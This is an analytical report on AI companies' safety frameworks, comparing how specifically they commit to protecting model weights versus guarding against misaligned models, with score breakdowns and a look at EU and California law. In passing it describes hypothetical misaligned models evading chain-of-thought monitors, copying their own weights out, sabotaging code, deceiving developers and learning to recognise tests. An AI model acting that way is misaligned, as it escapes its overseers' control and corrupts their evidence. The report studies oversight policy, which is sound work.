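The typical company scores far higher on security measures than on misalignment measures, but the gap varies a lot. It is 64 percentage points at Amazon and 44 at Microsoft, the two big cloud companies, compared with 26 at Anthropic, 10 at OpenAI and 3 at Google DeepMind, the three leading developers. Amazon earned its 74% on security with almost three pages that name its encryption standards and describe using formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves) to verify some controls. Much of what it describes is equipment from its cloud business.

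The median score is 28% for security and 25% for safeguards against misuse, such as filters and refusals, but only 6% for loss of control. The typical framework therefore covers security and misuse in similar, moderate detail and has very little on misaligned models.

The scores for standards are less one-sided. Google DeepMind gets the highest score for its security standard, 63%, because it cites RAND's levels and explains why each suits its threshold, but it gets only 25% for the security measures it would use. OpenAI gets 40% for its measures and 5% for its standard, since it doesn't specify how much security would be enough. AI Lab Watch had objected to OpenAI's list on similar grounds. The two companies' scores fit Google's habit of naming attackers and OpenAI's habit of naming controls.

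OpenAI also scores ten times as high for its loss-of-control standard as for its security standard. Its five claims about when a misaligned model would be safe at least describe what adequate protection would achieve, while its security section does not. xAI scored higher on loss of control too, by 25% to 13%, though its framework has changed since. A comparison of specificity should therefore distinguish between the parts of a commitment. Security commitments describe what a company will do in more detail than misalignment commitments at ten of twelve companies. They also define how much is enough more clearly at ten, but OpenAI is one of the exceptions.

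### What "vastly underdeveloped" means

Stelling and colleagues conclude that measures against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped" and that companies typically describe open research directions instead. They found no road map for Anthropic's affirmative case, no details of the approaches Google DeepMind was researching, and no measurable thresholds in OpenAI's five claims.

Other companies had even less on misalignment. Cohere deliberately left out risks from autonomous and self-replicating models, arguing that studies of these risks lack mature methods and clear accounts of how harm would occur. xAI set a limit for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. It set no such limit for loss of control, although it listed this as one of its two main risk categories.

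The researchers accept that companies may be vague because they are reasonably uncertain about what will work. That is a fair reason not to promise a particular technique, but a weaker reason to omit a deadline or a decision rule. For example, Google could have said that it would not use a model internally until its research had produced a safeguard, even without knowing what the safeguard would be.

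The size of the gap also depends on how SaferAI defined its criteria. A company earns 60% of its security score for defining its measures precisely and 40% for showing that they are sufficient. For loss of control, it earns 40% for credible plans to develop "assurance processes", 40% for evidence that these will be sufficient, and 20% for stating the assumptions behind them. An assurance process is a way of showing that a dangerous model will not cause harm, for example by using interpretability to detect deception.

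SaferAI was therefore grading controls for security and research programs for misalignment. It had asked for companies' research plans, so it isn't surprising that it found them describing research. A promise that a human will approve every change a model makes to training code might gain little credit under these criteria, even though it can be checked. SaferAI also counts measures that stop a model from copying itself out of the company as security. That makes sense for a security team, but it means that some protection against misaligned models raises the security score.

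The published loss-of-control scores also appear to contain a small arithmetic error. Applying the stated weights gives Anthropic 16%, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 24%, each two percentage points higher than in the table. The published figures fit weights of 30%, 40% and 20%, which add up to only 90%. Correcting the error would raise the median from 6% to 7% and reduce Google DeepMind's gap to one point, but it would not change the order of the companies.

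Security commitments are also vague for the most dangerous models. SaferAI found no definition of Anthropic's ASL-4 standard or of OpenAI's controls for Critical models. In the version of its framework that METR excerpted in December 2025, Microsoft wrote that "further work and investment are needed to mature security practices" for models at its critical level. It expected to need hardened workstations and physical limits on bandwidth, but hadn't settled the requirements. These passages also describe research directions. But companies have detailed security plans for lower levels, while most have no detailed plan for a misaligned model at any level.

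The ratings give security a modest lead on outside checks. OpenAI scores 50% for letting third parties examine how it monitors its protections, because it requires regular external audits of its security controls. It makes no equivalent commitment for its safeguards against misuse or loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic each score 25% on a separate criterion, whether auditors confirm that the security is sufficient, and no other company scores above 10%.

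Stelling and colleagues come close to comparing security with misalignment. Their assessment of risk treatment includes security, and they call loss of control the weakest area of risk treatment. But when they explicitly contrast the precision of different measures, they compare security (best score 74%) with safeguards against misuse (best score 40%). Comparing security directly with misalignment requires putting their tables side by side.

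### METR's list of common elements

The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison covers the same twelve frameworks and records which of nine elements each contains, without grading them. All twelve have mitigations for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. All but Naver's include security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests.

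None of the nine elements is protection against a misaligned model. METR defines deployment mitigations as measures against the unauthorized use of dangerous capabilities, which covers misuse. It discusses misalignment mainly as one of the dangers that some companies watch for, along with autonomous replication and harmful manipulation. The three dangers it finds most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. METR also notes that OpenAI lists a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards as a subject for further research, not as a category that triggers safeguards.

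Weight security is common enough that METR treats it as a standard part of a framework, but measures against misalignment are not. METR doesn't conclude which promises are more specific, and its count can't show this because it counts a single sentence the same as a three-page appendix. METR counts xAI as covering weight security because xAI stated that its "appropriate" standards would stop a motivated non-state thief, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for security measures because it described none.

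Some of the security passages that METR quotes also have qualifiers that weaken them. Meta promised protection against theft at its critical risk level "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which would have let the company decide that adequate security cost too much. Nvidia promised to restrict access to the weights of a frontier model to essential staff "initially", without saying for how long. The count of eleven frameworks out of twelve therefore makes the security commitments look stronger than they are.

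### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades what companies do as well as what they promise. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Five companies, including the three leading developers, also answered a survey. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within each area, and the institute published the average grades but not the individual ones.

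It covers misalignment mainly under "existential safety", which includes a company's strategy, internal monitoring and control, technical safety research and support for outside researchers. This was the weakest of the six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They argued that "detection is not prevention" and so questioned the reliance on interpretability and on reading models' chains of thought.

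The index credits Anthropic with solid tests for scheming and misalignment, but recommends that the company take prevention as seriously as detection. That criticism identifies a gap in the frameworks, since a developer can get better at detecting scheming without having decided how to respond to it. A framework would be the natural place to commit to a response, such as withdrawing a model from internal use if tests show that it has sabotaged research.

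The Future of Life Institute's index has no separate grade for weight security, and none of its 37 indicators is named for it. An indicator on how frameworks treat risk could cover it, but that grade would combine security with other safeguards. The three leading developers got a B-, a C+ and a C for their safety frameworks, which were better grades than they got for existential safety. The framework grades cover both security and misalignment, so they don't show that the developers' security commitments are better. The index provides evidence that companies are poorly prepared for misaligned models, but it doesn't show that they are well prepared to prevent weight theft.

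### The White House commitments

The best evidence that security commitments are not simply ahead of those on misalignment comes from an older set of eight voluntary commitments, which fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. One was to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them.

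The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024 for evidence on each indicator, with help from an AI search tool. They didn't use leaks, news reports or outside analysis. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they didn't or if the search found nothing relevant.

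The average score across all commitments was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On weight security the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. Wang and colleagues call this performance distinctively poor.

The commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the model weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. With sixteen companies, that makes 48 possible points, so if each indicator counts equally, the 17% average corresponds to 8 points. All 8 went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which averaged about 53%. Each of these five scored at least 60% across all the commitments, so as a group they still did worse on security than they did overall.

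A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights, not that the weights were unprotected. The companies had promised to invest in security but hadn't promised to publish an account of it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have kept quiet for security reasons. They add that the commitment was a poor fit for companies that mostly don't develop models.

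The need for secrecy can't fully explain why some companies published nothing about their security, because others published something. A company could say that it has an insider threat program without telling an insider how to evade it. Cohere, which scored zero, later published a framework describing multi-factor authentication, role-based access, and tighter limits on unreleased weights. Nvidia also scored zero and later described restricting access to weights to essential staff. Both might score higher in a new edition, though perhaps only because they have started to write about their security.

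The study has no matching score for misalignment. Its closest indicators are whether a company advances AI safety research and whether its red-teaming covers a list of risks that includes the control of autonomous systems. A company could satisfy the first by publishing good research while doing little to protect itself from its own models. So although the results show less public evidence for security promises than for most others made to the White House, they don't show that companies kept their promises about misalignment any better.

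### How security can lead on paper and trail in public evidence

These results are compatible because the two studies graded different things. Stelling and colleagues gave companies credit for describing what they will do, while Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that they had done it. A company that wrote a detailed security policy but published no evidence of following it would do well in the SaferAI assessment and might get no credit for fulfilling its White House commitment, whether or not it followed the policy.

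Timing adds to the difference because many of the security promises in frameworks apply only once a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, nearly five months after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. In 2024 it could have described the security it planned for such a model, but it couldn't have shown those protections in use under its policy. The White House commitment had no such threshold, so companies were already supposed to be protecting model weights.

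Misalignment can show the opposite pattern, with few written commitments but more public evidence. Companies publish alignment research and report tests of their models' behavior in system cards, often without promising to continue. Stelling and colleagues deliberately excluded such documents, although SaferAI had included them in its 2024 ratings. They reasoned that a paper or system card may describe something a company did once, while a framework commits it to ongoing work. This is the right choice for judging promises, but it probably counts against companies more on misalignment than on security, because a company like Anthropic publishes much more about misalignment outside its framework.

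The choice can also change how companies rank. SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta made more explicit commitments on modeling risks and monitoring released models. AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of evidence, had given Google 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index also ranked Google higher, with a C to Meta's D+.

Neither Stelling's team nor Wang's inspected a company's systems. Even the White House study's evidence of "practice" comes only from what companies chose to publish about themselves. The studies can therefore show that there is limited public evidence of security, but not whether the security itself is weak.

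### How far to trust the scores

Small differences in the SaferAI ratings mean little. Google's 25% for security measures combines 25% for how precisely it defined them and 25% for evidence that they are sufficient. If the graders had rated Google's definitions "moderately addressed" instead of "partially addressed", its security score would have been 40%, and the lead over loss of control would have grown from 3 points to 18. OpenAI's lead would have disappeared if its evidence on loss of control had been rated one step higher, which would have put both of its scores at 40%. The gaps at Amazon and Microsoft are too large for a one-step change to close.

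Stelling and colleagues also gave OpenAI credit for its five claims twice, once for setting a standard and once as evidence that its safeguards would meet that standard. A stricter grader could object that listing desirable properties doesn't show that a company can achieve them. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so readers who disagree can recalculate the scores.

Stelling and colleagues graded whether frameworks contain certain commitments, not how good the commitments are, so a high score doesn't mean that a promise is realistic. They gave G42 90% for describing its security standards in words. At the second of its four levels, G42 says it should be "highly unlikely" that even state-sponsored thieves could obtain the weights. That seems close to RAND's level 4, which Google recommends only for models that can automate AI research. G42 earned its score by setting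 a clear standard, whether or not it could meet it. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework.

The ratings' main limitation is that they are out of date. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and METR compared the same versions. Both companies have since rewritten their commitments on misalignment, so OpenAI is the only one of the three leading developers whose rated framework is still in force. Google's new periodic assessments should earn it some credit, but it dropped the monitoring threshold that partly accounted for its earlier loss-of-control scores. Anthropic replaced the affirmative case with regular reports, which could raise or lower its score.

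Stelling and colleagues lowered several of Google's and xAI's scores because of revisions the companies published during the study. Google, for example, lost credit for changing "will" to "may" in its language on updating safety cases. The Future of Life Institute assessed Anthropic's version 3 and Google's updated framework in July 2026, but it didn't grade weight security separately, so its assessment can't show whether the gap has widened or narrowed.

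## Whether borrowed standards explain the difference

In the frameworks that SaferAI rated, most companies described how they would protect model weights in more detail than how they would guard against misaligned models. One explanation is that people who draft security promises have more to copy from. The argument has four premises:

1. Information security has mature standards that auditors know how to apply.
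2. Developers borrow these standards when they write safety frameworks.
3. Borrowing makes their promises about model weights specific.
4. Nothing equivalent exists for misalignment.

All four are partly true, but the mature standards don't specify how strong an attacker a company should be able to stop. RAND's scale does, but RAND didn't intend it as a standard for auditors to enforce.

### How a security audit works

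ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to run a system for managing its security. The company decides which parts of its business the system covers, assesses the risks to them and chooses controls. It must then compare its choices with an annex of 93 controls and justify any it has left out. An auditor reads the documents and checks that staff follow them. A company that passes gets a certificate that lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

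SOC 2 is a report that accountants write about a company's controls, mostly for its customers. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Suppose a company says it closes employees' accounts within a day of their leaving. The auditor might take a list of everyone who left in the past six months, pick 25 names, and compare the date each person left with the date the company closed their account. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the report will list them as exceptions.

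The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a much longer catalogue, SP 800-53, with more than a thousand controls and refinements. Assessors check these by examining records, interviewing staff and testing systems. Many controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in, such as the time limit for closing unused accounts.

The first premise therefore holds, though these audits mostly check a company against its own choices. An ISO certificate could cover a company's customer database but not the computers it trains its models on. NIST defines low, moderate and high baselines, but an organization chooses among them by how much damage a breach would do, not by who might attack.

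The catalogue's decades-old general controls also need adapting to AI. NIST is still drafting "overlays" that apply them to AI systems and their components, including model weights. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), a discussion draft for one overlay, assumes that an organization already has the moderate baseline in place.

### What developers borrow

OpenAI borrows most directly from the commercial standards. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes regular SOC 2 Type II audits and a security program aligned with ISO 27001 and three related standards, two on personal data and one on cloud services. The related standards matter to customers who store data with OpenAI, but they have little to do with protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI also doesn't publish how it has settled the details that the standards leave to each company. For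 instance, it promises "regular review" of who can access model parameters without saying how often.

Google and Anthropic refer mainly to RAND's scale. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues cautioned in the RAND report that their lists of controls "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google quotes this warning to explain why it adopts only RAND's goals. RAND later outlined four options for a compliance regime. A government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, authorize developers to supply federal agencies, or give more help to developers that regulate themselves. Alternatively, an industry consortium could certify its members. These are proposals, so a company that claims to have reached level 3 can't yet show a certificate for it, as it could for ISO 27001.

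Google also recommends RAND levels for models that accelerate or automate AI research, though it admits that the scale is "not specifically designed to address this case". It uses the scale because it considers it the most useful reference in the area. This is good evidence that developers use whatever standard is available. But RAND's levels are ranked by how capable a thief they are meant to stop, and much of the danger from such a model comes from what it might do while Google is still using it.

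Developers had even less to borrow for RAND's top level, SL5. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that this level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Several groups have since tried to specify it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data center operators and chip suppliers, are drafting a technical roadmap and a standard. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

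Even at this level, the unsigned *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from existing standards. It builds on the rules the US Department of Defense applies to cloud providers handling secret information, which build on NIST's catalogue. It then changes the selection of controls and adds new ones. Borrowing evidently helps with a first draft, but defending against the strongest states also requires controls that nobody has yet standardized.

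Borrowing from outside sources has made OpenAI's and Google's security promises specific, but mainly about the part each company borrowed. OpenAI took security controls from commercial standards, while Google took descriptions of attackers from RAND.

### Whether misalignment lacks an equivalent

Companies already have standards for managing any kind of risk, including misalignment. ISO 31000 describes how to identify risks, analyze them, decide which are acceptable and treat the rest. ISO/IEC 23894 applies this process to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares such standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It finds that the standards offer a mature vocabulary and structure, with decades of use in fields such as aviation and medical devices. But the standards are often abstract, were not written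 for the most capable AI models, and change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and a developer may release a dozen models in that time.

Ziosi and colleagues found the opposite faults in the frameworks, which have concrete features such as capability thresholds but often don't explain why a company chose a threshold or how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. A developer could fix both omissions by borrowing from the risk standards. This would give it a better-justified threshold for misalignment, but the developer still wouldn't know which safeguards to apply once a model crossed that threshold.

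Much of ISO 27001 is abstract too. Its main requirements, like those of ISO 31000, concern how a company manages risk. It is more useful for drafting a commitment because it has an annex of controls and an industry of auditors who know how to test them. There is no accepted set of controls of this kind for misalignment.

The fourth premise is still too strong, because some ordinary security controls would also work against a misaligned model. SOC 2 auditors routinely check whether a second person approved each change to a company's software, and they could use the same records to check changes written by a model. Developers could therefore borrow more security controls for misalignment than they do, though no existing control would establish what goals a model has.

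### Four other explanations

The difference between security and misalignment commitments may depend more on what developers promise than on whether they borrowed existing standards. An auditor can observe a security control but has to infer a model's disposition from its behavior. On this view, even long work on standards might not give auditors a way to check whether a model is trustworthy.

Companies also have a commercial reason to protect weights, because training a leading model is very expensive and a competitor who stole one could avoid that expense. A company that already runs a security department has plenty of controls to describe when asked for a safety framework.

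Security teams also have decades of experience with criminals, spies and dishonest employees, and can describe these opponents by the money, staff and time they have. Nobody has comparable experience with a misaligned model that is trying to hide, and a new model may be better at hiding than the last.

Finally, developers may write what the law asks for.

### What the law asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI one way to comply with the AI Act. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also show compliance by other means, and the European Commission begins enforcement on 2 August 2026.

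The Code is far more detailed about weight security than about loss of control. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must then meet 25 security objectives, most of which come with a specific measure. These measures include keeping a register of every device and location that stores weights, checking at least every six months who is authorized to access unreleased weights, and using encryption of at least 256-bit strength. A signatory can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code thus covers both attackers and controls, which neither Google nor OpenAI fully specifies in its own framework. The Code mentions the RAND report as guidance that signatories can compare themselves with, but lets them choose how strong an attacker to plan for.

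The Code is specific about loss of control mainly when it covers testing. Every signatory must assess loss of control, which is one of four listed risks, and define measurable levels of it. Signatories must normally let qualified outsiders run tests, and the Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests. They must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But the Code doesn't require any particular safeguard. It gives eight examples of safeguards for all risks together, and only a few bear on misalignment. The most direct example is defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards, which is listed in a final entry for "other emerging" techniques.

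The Code's drafters could draw on established security practice. In *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, HackerOne, which sells security testing, recounts urging them to include red-teaming, schemes for reporting flaws, and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws). It says the final text reflects many of its recommendations. HackerOne has an interest in claiming influence, but its account suggests how security standards get into law. Hardly any vendors have established products for misalignment that they could recommend.

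California law treats the two subjects much more evenly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe their approach to ten topics. One is the security of unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. Another is the risk from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Each gets a single clause, and neither sets a minimum level of protection. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards, which favors security because more standards exist for it.

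The California law's reporting rules are stricter about misalignment than about security. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, as long as it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public can't obtain these summaries through the state's public records law.

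### OpenAI's answer to both laws

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of requirements. In the announcement, OpenAI called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties.

The EU Code clearly influenced the security section. OpenAI lists its measures under four headings that match four of the five in the Code's security appendix almost word for word: protection of unreleased weights, hardening of interface access, insider threats, and security assurance. But OpenAI left out much of the Code's detail. It promises encryption without setting a minimum strength and doesn't name the attackers it is defending against. It calls the document a public summary of its framework for the EU, so the full version may be more precise.

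On loss of control, OpenAI describes three levels of increasing autonomy and stealth. A model at the second level performs long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought. This describes a dangerous model more clearly than Google does, which refers only to getting around "basic" oversight. But OpenAI calls these levels exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement, and it doesn't attach safeguards to any of them. A short section on safeguards covers all four risks in the Code. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk.

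OpenAI has designated the document as its framework under California law, but it doesn't include the five claims about misalignment from the Preparedness Framework. A critic who accused OpenAI of ignoring those claims might therefore find it harder to argue that the company had broken its legal framework. The critic could still invoke the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. In practice, OpenAI's more detailed promises on misalignment may carry less legal weight than its vaguer ones.

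The law can't explain how the gap between security and misalignment commitments arose. Anthropic published its list of planned ASL-3 controls in October 2024, and OpenAI its security list in April 2025. The EU Code followed in July 2025 and California's law in September. According to Anthropic, the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform these laws. Companies therefore influenced lawmakers at first, and the laws have only recently begun to influence companies.

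### Three cases where the explanations differ

The explanations all fit the pattern of detailed commitments on security and vague ones on misalignment, but their predictions differ in three other cases.

| Explanation | Security against the strongest attackers | Safeguards against misuse | Containing a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed standards | Vague, because commercial standards don't reach that far | Vague, because there is no mature standard | Specific, because security controls apply |
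| Observable controls | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| Valuable property | Specific, because the best models are worth the most | Vague, because the victims are mostly outsiders | Specific |
| Known attackers | Vague, because the best state hackers hide their methods | Specific | Vague, because such an attacker is new |
| Legal requirements | As specific as at lower levels | As vague as promises on misalignment | Specific, at least in the EU |

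Developers' statements are vague in the first case, moderately specific in the second and specific in the third. None of the explanations fits all three cases.

### Security against the strongest attackers

Security promises get vaguer as the attackers get stronger. Google lists concrete measures for its level 2+, but for levels 3 and 4 it gives only one footnote each, with aims such as "further hardening of infrastructure" and no specific measures. Anthropic says it defined its early safety levels in significant detail and intentionally left the later ones largely undefined. OpenAI has published a list of measures for High models but not for Critical ones.

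One would expect this if developers rely on borrowed standards, which cover ordinary threats best. It counts against the idea that security promises are specific just because controls are observable, since an auditor could measure the capacity of a data center's only outgoing line as easily as check for multi-factor authentication. Wanting to protect valuable property doesn't explain it either, because a company has the most to lose from the theft of its best model.

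The difficulty of knowing the attacker explains the difference better. Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 as defense against institutions whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. A company can't list defenses against techniques it has never heard of, but it can promise measures that would work against many techniques, such as cutting off outside connections.

Anthropic's simpler explanation is that it was hard to choose safeguards for models still several generations away. This could also explain some of the vagueness about misalignment, since companies may regard the worst cases as a problem for later. But it can't be the whole reason, because OpenAI already rates one of its models, Astra, as Critical. Anthropic's other reason is the cost of meeting its higher levels. It could have defined them so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine their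 purpose.

### Safeguards against misuse

Misuse safeguards are the hardest case for the borrowed-standards argument because the commitment came first and prompted the technique for meeting it. When Anthropic set its ASL-3 deployment standard, which mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons, there was no established standard for how well a model should resist requests for help with such weapons. Anthropic says it complied by developing increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Some other companies then adopted similar classifiers.

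But SaferAI's median score for misuse safeguards was close to its median for security and far above its median for loss of control. If promises were specific because of mature standards, misuse should have scored much closer to loss of control. The legal explanation has a similar problem, because the EU Code covers both misuse and misalignment with the same eight examples.

Misuse and security also both involve human opponents, whom testers can imitate. A company can pay people to try to get weapons advice past its filters, count how often they succeed, and repeat the test after fixing the filters. Because these testers are trying to succeed, their failure is some evidence that the filters work. A misaligned model may have a reason to behave well in a test, so its good behavior is weaker evidence that it is safe.

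But some misuse safeguards are borrowed too. Bug bounties come from computer security, and customer identity checks come from banking. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, combines them with RAND's scale. In its example for cyberattacks, a model crosses the threshold if it solves half of the hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company must meet RAND's goal for level 3. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want to use its hacking abilities. METR warns that the safeguards in its examples may not be sufficient, but the example shows that a drafter can quickly write a specific promise by combining parts from several fields.

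Mature standards may matter most for the companies that know them best, but a company with that experience can still publish little about what it will do. Amazon, which sells cloud services to customers who ask for audits, got SaferAI's highest score for security measures. Google also sells cloud services, but its score was only about a third as high.

### Containing a misaligned model

A misaligned model might copy its own weights out of the company. Security teams would treat this much like theft by an employee, and promises about it are correspondingly specific. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists models among the insiders that signatories must guard against. It requires sandboxes (restricted environments in which a program can't reach other systems) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. OpenAI states that it runs its models in sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted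 by default.

The promises here on misalignment are about as concrete as those on theft, which suggests that misalignment is not inherently too vague for specific commitments. This also weakens the explanation based on known attackers, but only somewhat, because the drafters have in effect treated the new attacker as a familiar one. The borrowed-standards explanation and the one based on observable controls both predict this result, so this case doesn't favor one over the other.

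Borrowed standards work less well for sabotage. The Code's measure against sabotage of a model's training and use is to check training data for signs of tampering. This may catch an employee or an earlier model that has altered the data, but it would not catch a model that writes subtly faulty code when an engineer asks for help. Background checks, another of the Code's insider measures, have no obvious equivalent for a model. The closest might be tests of its inclinations, which would again require the auditor to infer a disposition.

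### How much each explanation accounts for

The best account combines two of the explanations. Developers seem to make specific promises when people can observe whether a safeguard is in place and when someone has already worked out what the safeguard should be. Standards bodies had worked out the safeguards for ordinary security long before the first safety framework, and the companies worked out many of those for misuse themselves within a few years. The controls for the highest security levels are observable but have not been fully worked out. People cannot yet check a model's disposition by anything as direct as inspecting an access log.

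Borrowed standards explain why developers can list so many controls against ordinary thieves, and partly explain why they list fewer against more capable ones. They can't alone explain most of the gap in specificity between security and misalignment commitments, because developers have been specific about misuse safeguards without a mature standard to borrow.

Knowledge of attackers explains only how a company can state how much protection is enough. RAND could define its security levels only because it could estimate what different thieves can afford. A misaligned model has no similar budget, because its resources are whatever access the company has given it.

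The value of the weights explains why companies have security departments, but not why they publish specific security promises. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, can be valuable too, but a company can't count the copies of them as it can with a weights file. RAND notes that these insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, which makes them far harder to contain than weights.

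Willingness also matters, and it is harder to measure. Developers could already promise that a human will approve every change a model makes to training code, using controls that auditors know well, but the three leading developers' frameworks contain no such rule. The new SL5 standard may help show whether developers are unwilling to commit or have lacked a standard to copy. If they adopt parts of it in their next frameworks, the lack of a standard was probably holding them back. If they still promise only "hardening" a year or two after a usable standard appears, cost and reluctance to be bound will be the better explanation.

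## How misalignment commitments could be made more specific

A developer willing to make binding commitments may still have good reasons to keep its misalignment commitments general for now. If it commits to the wrong test or safeguard, it will later have to either break the commitment or keep following it even though it does no good.

### The case for waiting

Anthropic says it can't yet say in much detail how it will handle future models, and one of its early promises suggests that this is true. In September 2023 it committed to define its ASL-4 level by the time it reached ASL-3. It had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. It had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but had not included the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. A spokesperson called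 the 2023 policy outdated and said that Anthropic had changed how its levels worked in October 2024. The original promise required tests for abilities that no model yet had, so the revision isn't surprising.

A company can also choose a measure that is exact but poor. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

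According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous by teaching it to reason better, without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which reduces this problem but makes the threshold less exact.

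For misalignment, a poor measure could do more harm, because developers can train on it. Suppose a company promises that its models will score at least 95% on an honesty test. Its engineers then have a reason to train the models to pass, and the models may learn to recognize the test instead of becoming more honest. The score would rise but become less informative. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has a similar worry and recommends that automated graders not see a model's written reasoning during training, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it.

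Companies can also game a specific rule. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* argues that no rule can withstand people determined to get around it, so commitments are hopeless without a strong safety culture. Mowshowitz was responding to David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned. Robinson thinks AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigor than the nuclear and aviation industries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. They are probably right that culture matters, but nuclear plants and airlines also follow very detailed rules, and outsiders can check whether a company followed a rule more easily than they can judge its culture.

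### The case for being specific now

Anthropic's lapsed promise about ASL-4 also supports making commitments specific. Because Anthropic had said what it would define and by when, Obsolete could show that the promise had lapsed. If a promise is too vague to be clearly broken, the public gets no warning, and employees have nothing to cite when they want to delay a launch.

Specific practices can also attract staff. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in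 at Anthropic, which would give its competitors a false idea of what matters to recruits. Still, candidates can only have this effect if they can name the practice that attracted them, such as letting outside evaluators in, and a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards is too vague for that.

It is less clear whether investors reward specific promises. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay in training its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it. The rise is poor evidence that investors like caution, though it suggests they didn't much mind a six-week delay.

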